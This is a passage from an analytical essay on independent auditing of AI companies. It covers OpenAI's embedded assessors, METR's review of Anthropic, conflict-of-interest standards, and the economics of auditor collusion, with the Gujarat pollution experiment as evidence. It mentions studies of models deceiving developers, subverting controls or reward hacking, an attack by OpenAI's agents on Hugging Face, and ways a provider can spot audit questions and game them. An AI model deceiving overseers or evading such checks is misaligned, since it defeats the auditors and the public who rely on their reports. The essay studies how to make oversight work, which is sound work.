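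The pledges are voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A company could hire its auditor on the last day of December and receive the first report years later. The commitment on Stan's list is to "hire an external auditor". Read literally, that lets the company choose either a research group with months of access to unreleased models or an accounting firm that checks whether its safety paperwork is in order.

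### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that it had chosen Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has occurred during internal use at OpenAI, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

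METR, a research group that measures what advanced AI systems can do, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose what to prioritize within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a further test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has the shortest assignment, lasting six weeks from early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They can see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with transcripts of earlier tests and the models' raw reasoning. A more complete assessment should follow in early 2027.

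Goodfire analyses what happens inside AI models. It will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The work may well make the models safer, but a relying party should hesitate to treat it as an audit, since its main readers work for the provider.

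Transluce has published the most detail about its terms. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks make sense for people who will handle valuable secrets, but a company could use its veto to keep out someone it expects to be difficult.

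If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If those steps fail, it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee, which is outside OpenAI's management, will receive the complete report, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public version. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure, and the procedure doesn't let an outsider decide at any stage.

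OpenAI's protocol also covers conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually means required gaps between working for a company and evaluating it, in either order. A gap makes a job offer less useful as a reward because the evaluator has to wait to take the job. It does little about an evaluator who hopes for an offer, unless the rules also cover informal talks.

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

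On 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more, saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The promise followed an attack that alarmed many people in the field, by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

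OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also pointed out that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both descriptions can be true, but the arrangement does not match what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the September pledge, and notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as a way to meet the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He is still glad of the pilot, because nobody forced OpenAI to admit anyone and he considers the partners credible.

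The difference matters because an assessor has to know that something exists before asking for it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted and which it declined, which is a safeguard against obstruction. But that won't reveal a worrying experiment that nobody mentioned, whereas an employee might hear about it at lunch or read about it on Slack. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

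### What employees may tell an auditor

Employees also need to feel safe talking to an auditor. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company spoke of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR. He also said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

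Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. If the three did mishandle secrets, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act, because a company that cannot trust its staff with confidential material will not give auditors access to it either. But the effect on other employees may be the same either way. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who believe that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with an auditor will probably be less willing to volunteer a concern.

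The advantage of OpenAI's list of approved employees is that the people on it know they have permission to talk, but other employees know that the company will hear of any serious conversation they start.

Apollo also may not publish anything that rests on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of the report, but when an employee describes a problem that left no written trace, OpenAI decides whether the public hears of it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

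### Who controls the published report

OpenAI's older contracts gave it far more control. In the excerpts OpenAI released in November 2025, an assessor had to submit its work for written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so the assessor needed OpenAI's consent to disclose either. OpenAI said it reviewed publications only for confidentiality and accuracy, and it allowed several groups to publish, including METR and Apollo.

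Under the 2026 terms, the assessors write their own conclusions, and the company can ask for redactions. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's conditions, which let OpenAI ask to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as an essential part of the pilot.

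Transluce has similar rights but accepted a bigger restriction. It may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can study at least one such model, but may describe it only in the version for the board committee. This undercuts one of the main reasons for embedding assessors, which is to learn about dangers that arise before release.

OpenAI also wants time to repair problems before anyone publishes them, according to one of the principles it issued in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Researchers who find security flaws in software commonly allow time for repairs, because early publication would help attackers. The case for delay is much weaker when the finding is about past conduct. If the lender has already refused hundreds of people unfairly, repairing the model before the report comes out does nothing for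 them, and they may never learn that they had grounds to complain.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most substantial report so far from an embedded team, shows how these rights work in practice. Published on 5 November 2026, it examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for using their models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds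 that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate, based on an index that combines benchmark scores, was a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

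METR published the whole range of figures, from 1.1 to 2.9. Each figure comes from a real analysis of real data, so an auditor could have published only 1.1 to reassure the public or only 2.9 to frighten it. Giving the whole range made it much harder for METR's own preferences to determine what readers concluded, although readers still have to trust that the range is complete.

Readers also have to take some of METR's review on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though METR said some redactions were hard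 even to describe without revealing the secret.

So readers know roughly where information is missing, but not what it is. Similarly, the lender's auditor might report that the gap in approval rates exceeded 0.05 but that the lender had removed the rates themselves. A regulator could act on that report if it trusted the auditor, but could not check the arithmetic. Many relying parties will have seen even less, because they learned of the result from news reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which called METR an "independent monitoring group".

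On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with its host, Anthropic, that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

In an earlier, harsher review in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the model Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe from automating research, and concluded that the company's evidence did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It published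 its original review along with an updated one, so readers could see what it had thought before Anthropic promised changes.

### AEF-1 and what it requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published the standard *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document its operating conditions at OpenAI, so it will report against a standard issued by a body that it leads.

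AEF-1 requires that the provider not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. For most other potential conflicts of interest, it requires only that evaluators disclose them clearly. A checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor. If a competitor owns shares in the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose the stake but can still do the work.

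In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed stricter conditions for embedded teams in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Under these conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings. No leading AI company should own or govern them, and they should have no other significant commercial business with such companies. The Forum also asks companies to admit several organisations and let them tell the public where they disagree. More than 100 people had signed the letter when it appeared, but no company has to follow it.

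### Objections to AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that the Forum's members are too close to the industry for the public to consider them independent. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He then wrote a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), about what AEF-1 leaves out.

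His best point is that the checklist covers only people who work for the provider during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left the provider last month or is discussing a job there. Conflict rules in other fields cover a longer period. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

The problem has already come up at METR. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman notes that one evaluator in the Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was still, correctly, "No". He also mentions that a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not include the move.

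In the Anthropic case, readers could learn of the job talks because METR, to its credit, disclosed them even though the checklist did not require it. A less scrupulous group could complete the checklist truthfully without mentioning such talks. Adding a question about recent and prospective jobs would fix this with very little effort. Excluding everyone with a recent job at an AI company would make qualified auditors harder to find, because those companies employ many of them.

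Conflicts of interest involving competitors are harder to handle. AEF-1 bans only the provider from controlling the evaluator, so OpenAI could in theory control the group that evaluates Anthropic, and vice versa. American heart associations face a similar conflict when they write medical guidelines. They let a panel member with ties to the maker of a rival drug join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

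Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which took an investment from Anthropic in 2025 and now examines the internals of OpenAI's models. He says the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI presumably knows about the investment and wanted Goodfire's help anyway. According to a press report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI had even considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer that Goodfire turned down. Relying parties may still wonder what Goodfire would do with an awkward finding about either its investor or a company that had considered buying it.

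The Forum's September letter partly answers this objection. It says that no leading AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, which would rule out control by a competitor as well as the provider. It might still allow a minority investment like Anthropic's.

The last objection is about donors. Bak-Coleman says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. He complains that AEF-1 doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. He asks how people would react if evaluators of BP and Shell depended on grants from those companies' shareholders.

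The comparison is fair as a test of appearances, and requiring evaluators to disclose their large donors' holdings would help. Which way such donors would push is less clear. A donor with shares in Anthropic might want it to look safe. But many people who fund AI safety do so because they think advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and they may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. METR doesn't seem afraid to upset Anthropic's investors in its reviews of the company, though two reviews are not much evidence.

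METR's policy on conflicts of interest is broader than the AEF-1 checklist. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff must imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust" in the assessment. This test would cover talks about a job, shares owned by siblings and investments held by donors without a separate question for each, but METR applies it to itself, which is a weakness.

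Neither a checklist nor a broad test can do much about an evaluator's desire for future access, as Bak-Coleman also observes. An evaluator can sell its shares or sit out an assignment, but every group in this field hopes the company will invite it back.

### The case for auditors whom the company admits

The best argument for using these auditors is that nobody else could do the job. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A company's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before the public sees it. The risk also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how the company responds to their alarms, which questioning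 the finished model cannot reveal.

Government officials can do some of this work, but the American federal center also tests by agreement with the companies and has stopped publishing its evaluations. A university team with no ties to the industry would be more neutral than METR or Apollo, but it would have to ask for the same access and might lack the skill to do the work. When OpenAI studied how much harm criminals could do by retraining one of its openly available models, it asked outside assessors to review its experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the big laboratories could run them. OpenAI changed its method in response to their comments and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

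Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. The right to publish the limits on their work gives evaluators some leverage, because a company knows that any refusal may appear in the report. A group that meets too many refusals can also leave and explain why, but few groups will want to threaten this often. METR, for example, has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and would lose a large part of what it studies if it broke publicly with any of them.

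Relying parties have reason to read an auditor's criticism and praise differently. When an auditor that depends on a company's goodwill says the company's evidence is inadequate, as METR did in May, its criticism deserves considerable weight because it goes against the auditor's own interest. A favorable report from the same auditor is weaker evidence, even if the auditor is honest, because a narrow scope or an unmentioned experiment could have produced it. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the companies pay assessors from a common fund, but each company would still decide whom to admit and what to show them.

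## Random assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks

An auditor can lose out by writing an unfavorable report about a company that chooses it, pays it or grants it access. Some regulators outside AI have tried to change this by taking the choice of auditor away from the company, paying auditors from a common fund, and having someone else repeat part of the work. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India, where a package of such changes cut false reports by about 80%.

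### When a bribe stops paying

Suppose a false pass is worth V to the lender whose true gap is 0.12. V includes the fine it avoids and the customers it keeps, and the lender will pay the auditor anything up to that amount. The auditor has to weigh the offer against the risk of a repeat check. If a check exposes the false pass with probability p, and exposure costs the auditor L in fines and lost business, lying costs the auditor p × L on average. The two can agree on a price only if V is larger than that, so collusion does not pay when

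p × L ≥ V

With V at $2 million and p at 0.1, L must be at least $20 million, which is more than a small auditor owns. A firm worth $3 million cannot lose more than that, whatever fine the law sets, so its expected loss is at most $300,000. The lender can easily offer more.

This condition is slightly stricter than the earlier one for a financially motivated auditor. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the loss there had to be nine times the gain. Here it has to be ten times, because an auditor who takes a bribe in advance keeps it even if someone later exposes the lie. The condition also assumes that the lender can pay in cash. If the lender has to offer indirect favors instead, which are worth less to the auditor than they cost the lender, a smaller L is enough.

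The probability p is the chance that someone repeats the audit multiplied by the chance that the repeat reveals the lie. If a checker repeats one audit in five and recognizes half of the false passes among them, p is 0.1.

### More checks, rewards and insurance

If the same checker repeated every audit, p would rise to 0.5 and L could fall to $4 million, but the checks would cost five times as much. Making each check more reliable may be cheaper. If the checker still repeated one audit in five but recognized every false pass, p would double to 0.2 and the required L would halve to $10 million.

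Another option is to reward auditors for the violations they find. An auditor who hides a violation then also gives up the reward s, and the condition becomes

p × L + s ≥ V

A reward of $1 million would reduce the required L from $20 million to $10 million. It would also tempt auditors to fail fair lenders, so the fund should pay only after someone else has confirmed the finding. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) examines another reason rewards are expensive. Nobody can tell in advance which auditors are honest, so the fund has to reward all of them for refusing a bribe. If one auditor in twenty is corrupt, 19 of every 20 rewards go to people who would have told the truth anyway, and it may be cheaper to tolerate some collusion.

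A regulator could also require auditors to post a bond, which they forfeit if caught lying. A $20 million bond would satisfy the condition, but few small firms could raise the money. Insurance is easier to obtain, but it weakens the deterrent because the auditor loses less if an insurer pays the fine. It also gives the insurer, which now has $20 million at stake, a reason to inspect the auditor's work before covering it. However, insurers often refuse to cover deliberate fraud, and then they have little reason to look for it.

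Future business can act like a bond. In the earlier example, each client was worth $2 million to the auditor in expected future profit, so a firm with ten such clients would lose $20 million if it lost its license. A licensing body can therefore deter such a firm without a large fine.

Heavier penalties for the lender can discourage or encourage bribery, depending on what they punish. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, showed that punishing a company's manager more severely raises the bribe that the manager may offer the auditor. If a bigger fine for failing the audit raises V from $2 million to $5 million, the required L rises from $20 million to $50 million. A fine for bribery lowers the required L, because the lender pays it only if someone exposes the collusion. If that fine is F, the condition becomes p × (L + F) ≥ V. With V at $2 million and F at $15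 million, an L of $5 million is enough, and a lender can usually afford a larger fine than its auditor can.

### The theory of hidden payments

The working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyzes how a supervisor and the person they supervise can cheat their employer together. In one example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the employer can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, it can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie.

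If the worker and the engineer can pay each other secretly, they will choose whichever report earns them the most in total and split the money. In the simplest version, where the employer sees only that the parts have arrived, this makes the engineer's reports worthless, and the employer would do better not to hire the engineer to inspect.

A flat fee from a common fund resembles the engineer's fixed salary. It removes the open incentive to please the company but does not prevent secret payments. Tirole noted that the employer can do better if it can tie the engineer's pay to later evidence of the parts' true quality. For the lender's auditor, that evidence could be a repeat test or the record of loans approved over the following year.

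Tirole also argued that long relationships make collusion easier, and thought this might explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. The same argument supports rotating auditors, although each new auditor has to learn the company's systems.

In Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model, shareholders can rely on an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, or pay for an external one, who never colludes. The best contract may involve sending in the external auditor at random. This supports repeat checks, but Kofman and Lawarree assume that the external auditor is honest.

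An auditor can also take money not to investigate. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from an agreement to misreport what the auditor found. If the lender pays its auditor to test only mortgages, a checker who repeats the mortgage test will confirm the report, so checkers also need the freedom to test what the auditor left out.

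### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of many factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

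In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The test covered all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit by a private firm. Most made textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system and kept the other 240 under the old one as a control group.

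Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

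Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of the control factories, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in boiler smoke. The colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors had apparently made up figures that were low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

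The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them, so the improvement was not only due to better auditors joining. But 39% of particulate readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings, so some auditors were probably still making up numbers.

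Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty control factories, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

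The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, since the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an accurate audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

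### Which changes mattered

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat measurements, because every factory under the new system got all four at once. The sample was too small to test each one separately. The accuracy bonus started a year later, and the pollution levels that auditors reported then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the control group. This suggests that the bonus helped, but at that point no randomly chosen group had the new system without the bonus.

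Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts business even when someone checks the work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring.

Gujarat adopted only some of these changes. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 but needed the High Court's approval, which came in 2015. J-PAL explains that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the officials can choose who audits which factory. But by 2019 nobody was repeating the measurements on site. Officials read the audit reports instead, which is a poor way to catch made-up readings. A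 former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later.

The 80% reduction is therefore evidence for the whole package, and nobody should expect the same from random assignment and fixed fees alone.

Random assignment may still do some good without the other changes. In 2011, Italy replaced mayor-appointed municipal auditors with randomly assigned ones. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found lasting improvements in municipalities' budget surpluses and debt repayments, largely because the municipalities increased their capacity to raise taxes. The effects were largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture. Barone, Conti and colleagues, in *Auditors conflict of interest*, also study the reform, which municipalities adopted at different times.

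The improvements in Italy were also larger where the auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests there may be a trade-off between bias and information, since a randomly chosen auditor may be more independent than one the mayor would have chosen but may also know less.

### Repeating an AI audit

Someone else can easily repeat a test like the lender's by submitting another 2,000 applications, but a different result does not prove that the auditor lied. Suppose the auditor reports a gap of 0.04 and the checker finds 0.12. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.022, so the difference between two honest estimates has a standard error of about 0.031. Two honest audits would differ by 0.08 or more about 1% of the time. A difference that large is a good reason to investigate but a weak basis for a $20 million penalty, especially if the checker repeats hundreds of audits. And if the true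 gap were 0.08, the checker would usually be unable to tell whether an auditor who reported 0.04 had lied or had drawn an unlucky sample.

The checker can avoid this problem by resubmitting the auditor's own list of applications. If the model has not changed and always gives the same answer to the same application, the decisions should match the auditor's records exactly. An auditor who invented the records would almost certainly fail this check. The lender would have to keep a copy of the model from the day of the test, and the checker could use an earlier commitment to confirm that it was the right copy. This method works less well for chatbots, which often answer the same question differently each time. The checker also needs a fresh sample, because resubmitting the same applications cannot show whether the auditor chose unrepresentative ones.

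Audits that depend on expert judgment are much harder to repeat. To repeat METR's assessment of Anthropic, a second team would need weeks of work and the company's permission to see the same evidence. METR's estimates varied so widely that another honest team could easily settle on a different number. Punishing evaluators for such disagreements would encourage them to copy one another. A checker could still verify narrower points, such as whether the interviews took place and whether the stored data produce the published figures.

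Random assignment also works best with a large pool of qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. Far fewer organisations can assess an unreleased frontier model, and a company could stay on good terms with all of them. Auditors would also need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year when learning about a company takes a lot of effort.

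The amounts at stake may be the biggest difference. The AI company in the earlier example stood to lose $200 million from a bad report, so to deter a bribe, the auditor would have to stand to lose as much, even if exposure were certain. No independent evaluator is likely to have that much money, so fines on auditors alone cannot prevent collusion over the most valuable models. Fines on the company for bribery would help, as would criminal penalties for the people involved.

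### Proposals for AI

A plan that Tech Policy Press published in July 2025 would have AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the time, this came to between $10 million and $50 million for each of the largest companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would both choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

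This would remove much of the pressure on an assessor to please one company. But if contributions to the fund are voluntary, its managers may worry about losing a large donor over a harsh report, much as the lender's auditor worries about losing a client. A compulsory levy would solve that problem. The plan also lacks random assignment and routine repeat checks, two important parts of the Gujarat package.

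Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a wider set of reforms proposed by the researcher Deb Raji. A national system would collect reports of harm caused by AI and use them to prioritize audits. An independent board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee their work, and a regulator would require companies to give certified auditors access to data. Raji was mainly concerned with journalists, academics and civil-society groups that have no contract with the company they investigate. Some have faced lawsuits or criminal charges for this work.

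Raji's proposal would also make collusion harder. Even a nonprofit auditor would have a certificate to lose, and a board could use reports of harm to direct repeat checks to the audits most likely to be wrong. But many nonprofit auditors represent people whom the system may have harmed, and may be inclined to find fault. To be fair, the board would have to check their failing verdicts as carefully as other auditors' passing ones.

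For companies that build the most advanced models, Brundage and colleagues combine their four assurance levels with an "auditor of auditors". They recommend that all such companies start at the lowest level, which they consider the best that current practice achieves. They also recommend that the companies closest to the state of the art soon move to the second level, which covers the whole organisation as well as individual systems. The top two levels need further research.

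The levels mostly describe how far the auditor has to trust the company. To make the auditor itself more trustworthy, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. They also want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their auditors. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which the new body would presumably inspect. Those evaluators know the practical problems well, but they should not have the final say on the rules.

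### The American accounting board

The model for the "auditor of auditors" is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned millions in consulting fees from it. The board is a private nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC, the securities regulator. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

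The United States added repeat checks, but listed companies there still choose and pay their own auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the SEC told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Gujarat changed who hires the auditor but left out the repeat checks.

There is some evidence that the board's inspections improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign companies listed in the United States in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016). Some of their governments let the board inspect local auditors and others did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also appeared to manipulate earnings less. These are indirect signs of quality, and countries that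 admitted the inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more careful.

Inspections do not catch everything in time. BF Borgers, the firm with the recycled working papers, was registered with the board throughout.

The inspectors can also fail. The accounting firm KPMG hired former employees of the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed the working papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle the SEC's charges over this and cheating on internal training exams. In the collusion condition, p is close to zero for an auditor who knows which audits the checker will repeat and lies only in the others.

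### Who assigns the auditors and checks the checkers

Whoever assigns auditors and repeats their work could also be biased or take bribes. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges in Gujarat might have begun to collude with auditors if the experiment had lasted longer than two years. An oversight board for AI auditors could fall under the industry's influence, as any regulator could. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting board and transfer its work to the SEC. The measure failed in the Senate, but the vote showed how much such a board depends on political support.

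A public lottery prevents an official from assigning a lenient auditor to a favored company. Someone still has to decide which auditors can enter the lottery, and a biased official could exclude the strict ones. Publishing the list of applicants, with reasons for each rejection, would make such exclusions easier to notice.

Random assignment also makes published records more useful for spotting dishonest auditors, because each auditor receives a similar mix of companies. Suppose 40% of lenders would fail an honest audit, and an auditor with 20 randomly assigned lenders passes 19 of them. An honest auditor would pass 19 or more only about once in 2,000 times. Anyone with the published verdicts could notice the discrepancy without trusting the coordinator. If lenders chose their own auditors, the same record would be weak evidence, since the fairest lenders might have picked that auditor. But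 the method needs many audits, so it would work for hiring software or loan models but not for the few companies that build frontier AI.

Rival checkers offer some protection when there are too few audits for statistics. Suppose a consumer group and an industry association each repeat one audit in ten, choosing independently, and always recognize a false pass. The chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, and the required L for the lender's auditor falls from $20 million to about $10.5 million. The lender would also have to bribe both checkers to be sure of avoiding exposure. But the calculation assumes that the checkers choose their audits independently and that at least one remains honest. If both need the same coordinator's permission to see the model, that coordinator can still stop them.

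## Choosing the test questions and keeping them hidden

A lottery can stop the lender from choosing its auditor, but someone still has to choose the questions, and that choice can decide the verdict before the test begins. Suppose 40% of the lender's applicants have strong credit records, and the model approves 90% of these in both groups. Among the other 60%, it approves 40% of group A and 20% of group B. The overall approval rates are then 60% and 48%, as before, and the gap is

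0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12

An auditor who fills 80% of the sample with strong applicants will find a gap of about 0.04 and pass the lender, while one who leaves them out will find a gap of about 0.20.

The provider can also produce a false pass if it can tell audit questions from ordinary ones, because it can then treat the auditor better than its customers. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta had tracked what Japanese regulators searched for and removed the scam ads that those searches would find, instead of screening all its ads. A provider may need to change very few answers. To pass, it has to falsify at least

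(true gap − tolerance) × questions in the smaller group

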